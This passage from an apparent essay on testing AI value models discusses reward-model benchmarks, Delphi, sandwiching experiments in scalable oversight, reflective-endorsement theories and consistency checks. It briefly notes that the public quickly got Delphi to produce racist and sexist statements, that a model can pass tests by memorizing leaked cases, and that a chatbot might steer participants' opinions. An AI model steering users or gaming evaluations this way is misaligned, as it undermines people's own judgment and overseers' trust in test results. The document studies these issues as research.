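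It first needs cases. It could draw them at random from its waiting list, but many would be as easy as the choice between flats where one was both quieter and lighter. In active learning, an algorithm instead chooses each new question to be as informative as possible, given the answers so far. Keswani and colleagues tried this on simulated people and found that it often learned their values from fewer questions than random selection did. But it did no better, and sometimes worse, when patients had many features and the simulated person's values changed drastically partway through. It also lost most of its advantage when the person's way of deciding was very different from the algorithm's model of it, for example when the person worked through a series of yes-or-no questions but the model was a weighted sum.

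These simulations were about learning values, but the lesson also applies to testing. If a test's questions are chosen to be the most informative under one theory of how people decide, the test can miss whatever the theory leaves out. Brown and colleagues' very short driving tests have this weakness, since they rely on the assumption that people decide by adding up weighted features. A hospital would do better to use both random and hard cases and report the results separately, because random cases give an estimate of how often the model errs in ordinary use, while hard cases show whether it can make difficult trade-offs.

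The hospital must also decide what to tell the judges. If it discloses that a patient damaged his kidneys by drinking, some judges will hold that against him, which they couldn't do if the hospital left it out. The decision therefore affects the reference judgments, and no medical fact determines which choice is right.

Then the hospital has to choose judges, who might be surgeons, patients on the list or members of the public. It must keep their verdicts on the test cases out of the model's training data, along with close copies of those cases. If the training data includes patients A and B with a wait of six years instead of five, the model can pass by memorization. Ideally, some of the judges should be people whose verdicts were never used in training, because a model can learn the habits of particular people.

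The usual score is the share of cases on which the model agrees with the judges. This counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal options the same as a disastrous one. Brown and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring how much the human would lose, but they needed the human's reward function. A rougher solution is to ask the judges how bad each wrong choice would be.

### What "informed" can mean

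More time makes a large difference on questions of fact. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people who had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story were right 48.6 per cent of the time. The published figure for people who could read the whole story is 93.5 per cent. Because the questions have known answers, we can say the extra time made people more accurate.

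It is harder to show that reflection improves judgments about values. A mother who would save her own child before two strangers without a moment's thought might change her mind after an afternoon with a philosopher, but we have no answer key to show that her new verdict is better. The commenter on Bridgers's post wrote that some people think snap judgments are an important part of being human. He added that people's considered conclusions depend on fairly arbitrary things, such as what they happened to read and how someone framed the arguments.

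More facts can also change people's answers, and so can presenting the same facts more vividly. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently when they read them than when they acted them out in virtual reality. It isn't obvious which group was better informed, because the readers may have been calmer, but the people in virtual reality had a better idea of what the action would be like.

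Expertise has a similar drawback. A transplant surgeon may know that 25 extra years is an optimistic estimate, but she also brings her profession's views about which patients deserve a kidney. Judges who discuss a case can correct one another's mistakes, though a confident speaker can also sway the rest.

Bridgers and colleagues would combine several of these aids. In one of their examples, carefully selected people discuss a series of questions, and an AI turns their answers into a draft constitution and shows how it would apply to particular situations. The people criticise the draft, and the AI revises it but objects when their criticisms contradict what they said earlier.

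An AI helper could catch many errors this way, but people may trust it too much. Bansal and colleagues (2021), cited by Bowman and colleagues, found that simple explanations from an AI system tended to make people trust it more than they should, which made the human-AI team perform worse. A helper from the same developer as the value model may also share the model's mistakes and pass them on to the judges.

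### Where a benchmark gets its answers

Researchers who build reward models usually test them on public benchmarks, which rely less on informed human judgment than one might expect. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used benchmark of the same name, which *Beyond Rubrics* still used in June 2026. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them from people's conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers and succeeds if it gives the highest score to the single right one. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time.

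| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers determined the right answer | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the answer, e.g. for a banned letter | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a check by hand | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied a marking scheme, then a check by hand | 96.7% |
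| Focus | 495 | The wrong answers responded to an altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers wrote questions with several right answers | 81.2% |

The last column shows the model with the highest average score, 84.1 per cent. Malik and colleagues deliberately used mostly questions whose answers hardly depend on anyone's values, because they wanted to avoid treating subjective preferences as correct. In the safety domain, they left out several kinds of request where people disagree about what a model should do, including "subjective matters". A high score is therefore good evidence that a reward model can recognise a false statement or an answer that strays from the question, but it is little evidence of how the model would choose between the quiet flat and the light one.

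The heavy use of language models as graders also weakens the benchmark's independence. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. The team took answers from many models to limit this effect.

A benchmark can leave out contested cases even when its judges are experts. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered experts $250 an hour to help build *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark of questions about images. Three annotators compared each pair of long answers on general topics. The researchers discarded a pair if all three gave different verdicts, or if most thought the answers equally good. Only 654 of the 5,211 items in the finished benchmark test which of two equally correct (or equally incorrect) answers people prefer. The best models chose the right answer on 72 per cent of all items, compared with 50 per cent for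 guessing.

Some researchers use people's preferences as the reference. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with people's choices between pairs of answers, leaving out ties. On 376 general prompts, a proprietary reward model predicted the preferred answer 74 per cent of the time and a public one 60 per cent. On maths the figures were 88 and 71 per cent. The people choosing did not have to be especially well informed, so the test measures agreement with ordinary preferences.

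### Delphi

Delphi was a much more direct attempt to learn moral verdicts from cases. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. The model was surprisingly sensitive to context. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

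Delphi was right on 92.8 per cent of the judgments held back from training, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, then a leading language model. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), the journal version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues, added GPT-4, which scored 79.5 per cent. Delphi's lead partly reflects familiarity with the dataset, since GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some examples. Many of the held-back cases were probably easy, since Delphi reached 86.9 per cent with only a thousandth of the training examples.

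The researchers put Delphi online, and the public sent it more than four million queries. Visitors quickly got it to make racist and sexist statements. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* gives a milder example. Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable and spending $15,000 or $15 million as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Within days the website carried a disclaimer.

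Talat and colleagues argued that the whole project was mistaken, however accurate Delphi was. A held-back test is informative only if its cases are representative, and they saw no way to show that a set of short descriptions represents all the situations that call for moral judgment. The descriptions also leave out context that might change the verdict. Many do not concern morality at all. One example is drinking soy milk despite an allergy, which Delphi called bad. They also argued that such a model can at most mimic the judgments that particular people made at a particular time.

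The complaint about representative cases is the hardest to answer for a system meant to judge any kind of case. It is less serious for the kidney model, because a hospital can sample from its list of patients. The complaint about mimicry is also right, and Jiang and colleagues seem to have accepted much of it. In 2021 they wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time. In 2025 they described the same figure as the rate at which Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels. They also noted that most of those workers were educated white Americans, and said that they themselves did not necessarily endorse the judgments.

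The 2025 paper also experiments with adding general principles to correct prejudices that the crowdworkers shared. By 1971, Rawls had similarly come to argue that principles should sometimes overrule widely held verdicts. Letting principles overrule verdicts may well make a better moral guide, but the verdicts are then no longer the final standard, and the tester needs some other way to tell when a principle should overrule them.

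Researchers have since applied the same method with better-informed judges. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' judgments of novelty, feasibility and probability. On held-back pairs, the biology model agreed with the scientists 69 per cent of the time on novelty, 62 per cent on feasibility and 67 per cent on probability. These scores are far below Delphi's, but they don't make the biology model worse, because its cases were much harder than deciding whether it is good to help a friend. Comparable reviewers agreed with one another only 61 per cent of the time.

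### Sandwiching

All these tests depend on the judges understanding the cases, which they may not do when a model has knowledge they lack. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests whether people can still supervise such a model. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from experts, who only mark the results at the end. If a method of supervision keeps passing this test, it might also work on tasks where no expert is good enough to mark the answers.

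Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of nonsense. A group of people without medical training would try to get the model to give only sound advice, and doctors would then judge whether they had succeeded.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used stored answers instead of the experts. People answered difficult exam questions, and questions about long stories under the five-minute limit, with and without a chat assistant that often made mistakes.

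| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The teams beat both the people and the model, which is encouraging. But each column is based on four participants and 100 questions per condition, after the researchers removed one person from each group for doing too well alone. The participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors would not. At 99 per cent confidence, the four participants' pooled exam answers were right only 81 per cent of the time. Participants also found the model less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it was more likely to make things up.

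Sandwiching needs experts whose judgments everyone accepts. Medicine mostly has them, because patients' outcomes help show whether doctors were right, and doctors who are often wrong can lose their standing. Law has them to a lesser extent, since lawyers disagree about hard cases but courts eventually decide many of them. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests sandwiching for texts whose factual content non-experts struggle to judge, such as material on computer science.

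It is much less clear who the experts on values are. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the model as between laypeople and experts on some dimension of capability. For ethics, we would have to say what that dimension is. Moral philosophers know more arguments than most people, but they reach opposite conclusions about what to do. Choosing a bishop or a utilitarian as the judge would decide in advance which answers count as correct in many cases. The people affected by a decision have a claim to be heard because they have a stake in the outcome, not because they know more.

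Many practical questions mix the two kinds of issue. A kidney specialist can estimate how many years each patient would gain, and a sandwiching experiment could check whether non-experts with an AI reach the same estimate. But her training doesn't settle whether three elderly dependents should count for more than a longer working week. The more recent experiment in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) has a similar division. A user directs a model to build software that the user can't fully specify or check, and an expert who took no part in the work evaluates it. The expert knows far more about software, but the user remains the authority on what the software is for.

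### From sampled cases to unfamiliar ones

Suppose the kidney model agrees with the judges on all 300 cases that the hospital drew at random from its list. If the model were wrong about 1 per cent of the cases on the list, the chance of no mistakes in 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but only for cases on that list.

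For cases outside the list, the hospital has to assume that the model reached the right answers for reasons that will still apply. The patients who have waited longest may also tend to have the most dependents. If so, a model based only on waiting time would give the same answer as judges who care only about dependents in nearly every case on the list. That model would get many cases wrong at another hospital, where many patients with large families have just joined the list.

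Some evidence suggests that good scores on sampled cases do not always predict good performance in new uses. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a language model. The reward models with higher benchmark scores chose better answers, with a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models for RLHF, in which training changes the answers that the reward model scores. Among reasonably good reward models, a higher benchmark score made little difference, and results fell sharply when the reward model and the model in training came from different families. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. Both papers measured general performance, so they are only indirect evidence about values.

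A tester can examine the assumption about reasons by holding back a whole kind of case instead of a random sample, for example by training the model on who should get a kidney and testing it on who should get an intensive-care bed. If accuracy falls a long way, the tester should not expect the model to do well in a third setting. The tester can also alter familiar cases and ask people to judge the new versions. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations of varying complexity for Delphi, adding details that could change the verdict, as with the bear.

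Looking for cases on which two models disagree after both have passed the same test may be more efficient. A model that relies on waiting time and one that relies on dependents will disagree about a patient who has waited ten years and lives alone. If the judges have a clear view about that patient, at least one of the models is wrong. The public tested Delphi in a similar way by trying to make it fail, and within days found problems that the held-back cases had not made obvious.

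The commenter on Bridgers's post suggested that an AI could eventually do without a committee to review its proposals, because a committee is a physical system and an AI that predicted its decisions accurately would not need it to meet. But somebody would have to check those predictions against the decisions of real committees. Even a long run of correct predictions on ordinary proposals would not show that the AI could predict the verdict on a very different one, and the only direct way to find out would be to have the committee review it.

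## Endorsement after reflection as the reference

People often regret choices they made in ignorance or in a hurry. A man views a flat for ten minutes on a Sunday morning, signs the lease, and discovers the next Friday that it is above a nightclub. A value model trained on his choices would record that he preferred this flat to a quieter one. But he would say he never wanted to live above a nightclub, and most of us would believe him.

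This suggests scoring a value model against reflective endorsement, the approval a person gives, or would give, after learning more and thinking longer. Bridgers left open which conditions are best for judging, and supporters of reflective endorsement try to specify them.

Their standard lets people be wrong about what they want without handing the decision to an expert or a rulebook. The man with the lease overrules his own choice. The standard also leaves room for moral progress. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that many people alive today remember segregated buses. A value model that perfectly matched the views of many white Americans in 1950 would have rated them acceptable. If a practice we now find normal is just as bad, checking a model against present opinion will not reveal it.

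### What each proposal idealises

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls developed his method of collecting judgments into what he called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the moral judgments she makes calmly and confidently, and looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and she continues until her principles and judgments all fit together. In the wider version, she also considers rival moral theories and the arguments for them.

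Suppose someone thinks it wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but acceptable to buy the suit when the money could have saved a child abroad. She has not found a relevant difference between the two cases. She has to find one or change one of her verdicts, and Rawls leaves that choice to her. He idealises only the fit among her convictions, so she need not know every fact or become a kinder person.

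Other philosophers appealed to an idealised judge. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines all of them vividly, has no stake in the outcome and no special attachment to anyone involved, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Because the observer isn't any particular person, we can learn little from the theory about what would suit one person and not another.

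In a theory published in 1979, Richard Brandt called a person's desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts while nobody flatters, pressures or rewards her. Someone who craves cigarettes might lose the craving after picturing a cancer ward enough times. If the craving survived, it would count as rational for her.

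In 1986, Peter Railton added a distinction between what an idealised person would want for himself and what he would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. A fully informed and rational Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The distinction is needed because the idealised and actual person are in different situations, so different things may be good for them. For example, a man who knew everything would have no use for an encyclopedia, but he might still want his actual self to buy one.

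Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, turned this family of ideas into a goal for a very powerful machine. He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposes that an AI should work out humanity's volition in the same way. It would do what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Each clause idealises something different:

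- Knowing more corrects factual mistakes, like Fred's about the boxes.
- Thinking faster, which Yudkowsky extends to thinking smarter, finds better ways of getting what one wants.
- Becoming more the people we wished we were removes motives that we reject. If Fred decides to kill a man out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the decision is not part of his volition.
- Growing up further together adds the influence that people have on one another, because nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

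The AI would act only where the resulting wishes of different people largely agree. Whether they would agree is a question for later. Yudkowsky also named three things that can make one person's volition hard to read. "Spread" means that it could come out in several ways, depending on chance. "Muddle" means that it contradicts itself, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Box B is a very short distance from Fred, but he would find a result at a long distance incomprehensible.

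Yudkowsky wanted the machine to stop and ask its programmers where spread and muddle are too great. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement in the online encyclopedia Arbital, idealises people even more. They would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments and understand themselves perfectly. According to the article, the proposal is only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal.

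Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. It specifies an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value in ideal conditions, instead of listing them (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely enough for a machine. He imagined a simulated person in ideal working conditions, with a safe environment, an enormously powerful computer and as much time as they liked, all to use as they chose. At the end, the person would write down a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and the AI's goal would be to score well on it. Christiano did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

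### A test that a hospital could run

We can observe some of this reflection. For example, a panel member can read a patient's file, sleep on it and vote again. We can only predict the rest, such as what she would think after a thousand years with every fact available. A tester can use only the observed reflection as a reference.

The hospital whose value model ranks kidney patients could check the model against the choices people make after deliberation. A hundred people see patients A and B and give a quick verdict. The model predicts the verdict each person will give after a day of reading the medical evidence, questioning a surgeon and hearing from people who disagree. The hospital hides the predictions from the participants and the people guiding them, so that the predictions can't influence either group. After deliberating, the participants choose again, and the hospital compares their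 choices with the predictions.

The raw score can be misleading. If 70 of the 100 people keep their first verdict, a model that always predicts no change will be right 70 times. A better model might correctly predict 20 of the 30 changes but wrongly predict a change for 10 of the people who keep their verdict, for a score of 20 + 60 = 80. The ten-point gain over always predicting no change is the evidence that this model has learned something about reflection.

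The hospital should also have another group answer twice without deliberating in between, because some people change their answer whether or not they have thought about it. It should vary the deliberation too, for instance by letting half the participants hear the case for patient A first and the other half the case for patient B first. If the two halves reach different verdicts, there is no single "verdict after reflection" for the model to predict. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the new verdicts last.

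This reference is available now, and it is more independent of the model than most, because people produce the answers after the model's predictions are fixed. But passing the test would be little evidence that the model is right about reflection that nobody can carry out. Two models could make the same predictions about every deliberation a hospital could ever organise, yet differ on what the same people would conclude after a thousand years. No observation would ever be evidence for one model over the other, just as none could settle what Armstrong and Mindermann's commuter wanted.

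We believe astronomers when they predict eclipses thousands of years ahead, though we will never see those predictions tested. They rely on laws of motion that they have tested many times and have good reason to think will still hold. Nobody has comparable laws of how people's values change. Testing a model on longer deliberations would help a little. If its predictions hold up over a day, a month and a year, we have some reason to trust them over two years. Such tests would not give us the same reason to trust its predictions of what people would value with full information, because a mind that could hold every fact would differ from ours in more than how much it knew.

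The deliberation in Christiano's proposal is hypothetical by design. No computer could run it, so the AI would have to reason about how it would end. The people living with the results would have nothing to check the AI's conclusions against.

### Which version of the person counts

Even if we could make such predictions reliably, we would still have to say which idealised person to ask. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he had come to doubt the claim that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of her would value it. He had long held something like this view himself. If the claim is right, the idealised person's approval makes things valuable, so there is nothing else to check her verdicts against, as there would in principle be if she were only a good detector of value.

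One of his examples is a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. Should her idealised self read it? She would call the change brainwashing before reading the book, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. Both descriptions fit the facts, and she can't appeal to an independent truth about value to choose between them.

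The order of a person's experiences may also affect her values. If she reads one book before another, or meets a particular friend at twenty instead of forty, she may end up with different values even if she eventually has all the same experiences. In that case, many fully informed versions of her disagree and nothing marks one of them as the real one, which is Carlsmith's objection from indeterminacy.

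David Sobel argued in 1994 that one mind may be unable to hold full information. To compare two lives fairly, an adviser must know what each is like from the inside, but some lives depend partly on ignorance of the alternatives. Someone who has lived as a rock star cannot then experience an Amish childhood as an Amish child does. The adviser could live each life in turn, with amnesia in between, but at the end she would still have to weigh memories of lives that each seemed best by its own standards. Sobel also worried that a vastly improved adviser might see an ordinary life as we see severe brain damage, and decide that her actual self would be better off dead.

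Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that people appreciate a life through their own character. A shy person and a gregarious one experience a crowded party differently. To appreciate both lives, the adviser would need incompatible traits. Even if she had them, she would be so unlike the person she was advising that it is hard to see why her approval should settle what is good for that person.

The obvious remedy is to specify the right kind of reflection. Carlsmith considers three ways of doing this and finds a problem with each:

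- We could let the facts decide, by giving the person full information and nothing else. But facts do not tell her how to balance a simple principle against a strong intuition, or whether to trust her calm moods over her passionate ones.
- We could use the kind of reflection she now favours. She may be torn about that as well, and if she isn't, her present opinion about how to reflect becomes the one opinion that she can never correct. She might favour a method that locks in her ignorance.
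- We could use the kind of reflection she would favour after reflecting properly. This is circular, since we have not yet said what reflecting properly means.

Requiring that people endorse a method of reflection after going through it does not help much, because a sufficiently thorough brainwashing would leave its victim grateful for it. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* has the same difficulty. It lets a person consider more arguments as long as they are not "hacking my brain". To apply that condition, we need to know which changes of mind are hacking and which are learning, the same question the altruist had about the novel.

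Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He wanted the machine to extrapolate our wishes in the way we would wish, and to rewrite its own method if we would prefer another. But he accepted that it has to start with a method the programmers choose. He also acknowledged that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final methods, each acceptable by its own standards, or might all lead to the same one, and he did not claim to know which would happen.

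In 2005, David Enoch asked the more basic question of why anyone should idealise at all. If several people look at a clock, we trust the one who is sober and has good eyesight, because the time is a fact and that person is more likely to get it right. Someone who believes in independent facts about value can defend reflection in the same way, but this defence is not available to someone who believes that our attitudes create value, because on that view there was nothing for our unreflective attitudes to get wrong. Enoch suspected that theorists who hold this second view idealise only to avoid embarrassing results, such as having to say that it is good for Fred to get an empty box.

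Carlsmith also objects to the theory's passivity. Suppose a woman has full information and asks what to do. Under the theory, she should do whatever she would do with full information, but she already has it, so this gives her no guidance. She has to decide for herself, and Carlsmith sees no reason why she may not also decide earlier, before she has full information. When a friend was upset to think that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that he was free to reject that self. If Carlsmith is right, a person could reasonably refuse to be bound by their idealised verdict even if a value model predicted it perfectly.

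### Correcting mistakes without defining value

Simple cases allow a good answer to Enoch. Fred wants the diamond and does not care about boxes, so telling him where the diamond is connects his existing desire to the thing he desires. This takes a fact about the diamond but no independent fact about value. Sobel defended idealisation along these lines in 2009.

Carlsmith accepts this answer but thinks it covers only a small part of what people want from reflection. It works for a man who wants his puppy to be happy and does not know that the puppy is an unconscious robot. It works less well for a woman who is passionate about a cause and discovers that her passion comes from a wish to impress a friend. She might abandon the cause or decide that a silly motive led her to something worthwhile, and the discovery alone does not make either response a mistake.

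Carlsmith allows that the different kinds of reflection might converge, in which case it wouldn't matter which one we chose, but nobody has shown that they would. He gives more weight to the idea that we can tolerate a lot of vagueness. Some men are plainly bald, even though there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. Similarly, the plausible idealised versions of Carlsmith may disagree about other things, but none of them wants to spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats. A value model that recommended either to him would be wrong whichever of these versions we checked it against.

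Yudkowsky had a similar idea about prohibitions. Suppose it is 80 per cent likely that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. An objection from a distant self should therefore count for more than a recommendation. By the end of the document he was no longer sure that this rule belonged in the machine's starting design, but it seems sensible for a tester, who would then need much less agreement among possible selves to fail a model than to pass it.

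Another suggestion, raised in discussion of Carlsmith's essay, is to idealise a person in small steps, with each version approving the next. Carlsmith thought this reasonable. A person might trust her judgement more when she is rested than when she is exhausted, and trust her rested self to decide whom to consult. The early steps are easy because they fix obvious problems, but once those are fixed, she has to make hard choices about which kind of person to become.

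These replies suggest a more modest position, that reflection corrects mistakes but does not define what is valuable. Rereading a letter can likewise reveal a wrong date without defining what makes a letter good. On this view, the tester only has to look for particular mistakes that people can recognise, such as a false belief, a forgotten consideration or a contradiction, and does not need to appeal to an ideal self. For example, if a panel member chose patient A because she misread his age, and changes her verdict when someone points this out, the tester should remove her first verdict from the answer key.

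I think this is the most defensible version of the standard, though... 

it comes at a price. Once the man looking for a flat knows about the nightclub, the rent and the light, he may still hesitate between quiet and light. If he changes his mind three times that evening, none of the changes need correct a mistake, and the modest position does not say which of his verdicts a value model should match.

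### What happens when people reflect

There is little evidence on actual reflection, but it bears on whether people reach a stable view. Studies could show movement, which means only that people change their answers; stability, which means that the new answers last; or convergence, which means that different routes lead the same person to the same answer.

Professional moral philosophers have reflected more on moral puzzles than almost anyone. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether this reflection protects them from being swayed by the order in which they read the puzzles, an influence nobody would defend. In one well-known pair of puzzles, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander acts. In the first, he can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, he can stop it only by pushing a man in front of it. People who read the pushing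 case first tend to judge the two acts more similarly than people who read it second.

The order of the cases affected the philosophers' answers about as much as it affected those of other academics and of people outside universities. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for reflective equilibrium, in which principles are supposed to help correct unreliable judgments about cases. If the order in which cases happen to appear shifts both the judgments and the principles, the two can fit together perfectly and still be products of that order.

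In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue or said they had held a stable opinion before the study. Judgments still shifted, which counts against both stability and convergence, at least for these puzzles. But the puzzles are famous because people are drawn to conflicting answers, and a short pause during a survey allows little reflection. The studies do not show what the same philosophers would conclude after a month of working on both cases together.

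In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to spend seven minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot, answering similar questions in writing, or watching an irrelevant video. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Everyone then discussed the policy in groups of three for ten minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the policy on a seven-point scale at the start, after the seven minutes, and after the group discussion.

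| Seven minutes spent | Changed their rating | Switched sides | Average change in those minutes | Average change by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to the chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Writing alone | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Watching a video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |

(Switching sides includes moving to or from a neutral position.) In the last row, more than one person in six gave a different rating after watching a video unrelated to the policy, so much of the movement in the other rows may have nothing to do with reflection. The chatbot added about 13 percentage points to the share who changed their rating.

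By the end of the discussion, the differences between the conditions had disappeared. People who had watched the video caught up by changing more during the discussion, an average of 0.70 points compared with 0.55 for those who had talked to the chatbot. On average, participants moved about a third of a point against both facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement, and hardly moved on broadcasting. The direction of change did not differ between conditions.

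Three different preparations led to similar average changes, which is a mild sign of convergence. It is only mild because averages can match while individuals reach different views, each person went through only one preparation, and all three preparations were followed by the same kind of discussion. Opinions within the groups drew closer together, most of all in the groups that had used the chatbot, but agreement between three people does not show that one person would reach the same view after different preparations. The final survey came straight after the discussion, so the experiment does not show whether people's views were stable.

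Li and colleagues mainly studied how well groups argued. Groups that had used the chatbot argued better than groups in the other two conditions. The improvement was small to moderate and appeared mostly in groups whose members disagreed. They used the same language model to run the chatbot and grade the discussions, though they checked the grades against another model and against people's judgments of 108 messages. The better arguments are encouraging, but they are not evidence that anyone's final opinion was closer to what they would hold after much longer reflection.

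The chatbot may have steered people, although its instructions forbade it to persuade anyone, praise or criticise a view, or try to make people less extreme. The instructions also gave it the participant's first rating and allowed it to point out assumptions and raise one competing consideration. Choosing which consideration to raise gave it some influence, however neutral its tone. Li and colleagues argue that the equal changes by the end make systematic steering unlikely. They are probably right about a large push in one direction, but the chatbot could have pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, and the two effects would cancel in the average. The group discussion could also have hidden an earlier effect. The researchers warn that even a carefully neutral chatbot might shift opinion without anyone intending it.

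Writing alone also influenced participants. They ended up with slightly more extreme views than those who watched the video, and they rated their understanding of the policy lower. Any way of helping people reflect may affect the result.

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used reflection to build a value model for each individual. In the first of their two studies, 21 people watched a simulated farm where a blue agent gathers apples among other agents that have their own orchards. Each participant judged whether the blue agent was behaving respectfully in a few examples and explained why. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others to consider, and the participant replied. The reward model was a language model given the whole conversation. Each participant then labelled 50 new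 scenes.

The participants meant very different things by respect. One cared only whether the blue agent stayed on its own land, while three each used seven features. The personal reward models matched their users' labels 68 per cent of the time, adjusted for the unequal numbers of respectful and disrespectful scenes. Similar models given the examples and explanations, but not the reflective dialogue, did so 59 per cent of the time. In the second study, nine people judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, and the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. In that study, an ordinary neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels did better than both, at 79 per cent, but it needed five times as many examples.

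Blair and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that structured reflection works. They may be right, but the participants labelled the scenes only after the dialogue, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Only the reflective model had access to that dialogue, so some of its extra accuracy could come from predicting opinions that the system had helped to create. Without labels from before the dialogue, we can't tell how much. Nobody labelled the scenes again later or went through a different dialogue, so the study also provides no evidence that the participants' views were stable or would converge.

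Both AI studies could have measured steering by randomly assigning people different guides. One guide might suggest that respect is about property, and another that it is about sharing the work of clearing rubbish. If participants reached the same definition whichever guide they had, a tester could be fairly confident that it was their own. If their definitions followed the guide, the reference would partly consist of the guide's suggestions.

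## Consistency tests as a substitute for a reference

Checking a model against written rules, informed judgment or reflection requires people to supply the right answer, and for some questions nobody can. A consistency test needs only two answers from the model that cannot both be right. For example, if a model values cleaning one river at $500 but cleaning that river and another one at $300, a tester can object without knowing what clean rivers are worth.

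Consistency tests are easy to run at scale because a program can generate thousands of related questions and compare the answers. They work even on questions too hard for any human judge. They don't use annotators' verdicts, so they can't repeat the annotators' mistakes. A reference should be available now, independent of the model and usable on unfamiliar cases, and consistency tests do well on all three. It is less clear why passing them should matter, since a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong.

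### Finding errors without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such tests for AI systems that are better than people at a task. The tester looks for a relation P between questions that guarantees a relation Q between their right answers, whatever those answers are. If f is the model, it should satisfy

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

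For example, a team that wins the World Cup must first survive the group stage. A model that gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning should therefore give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

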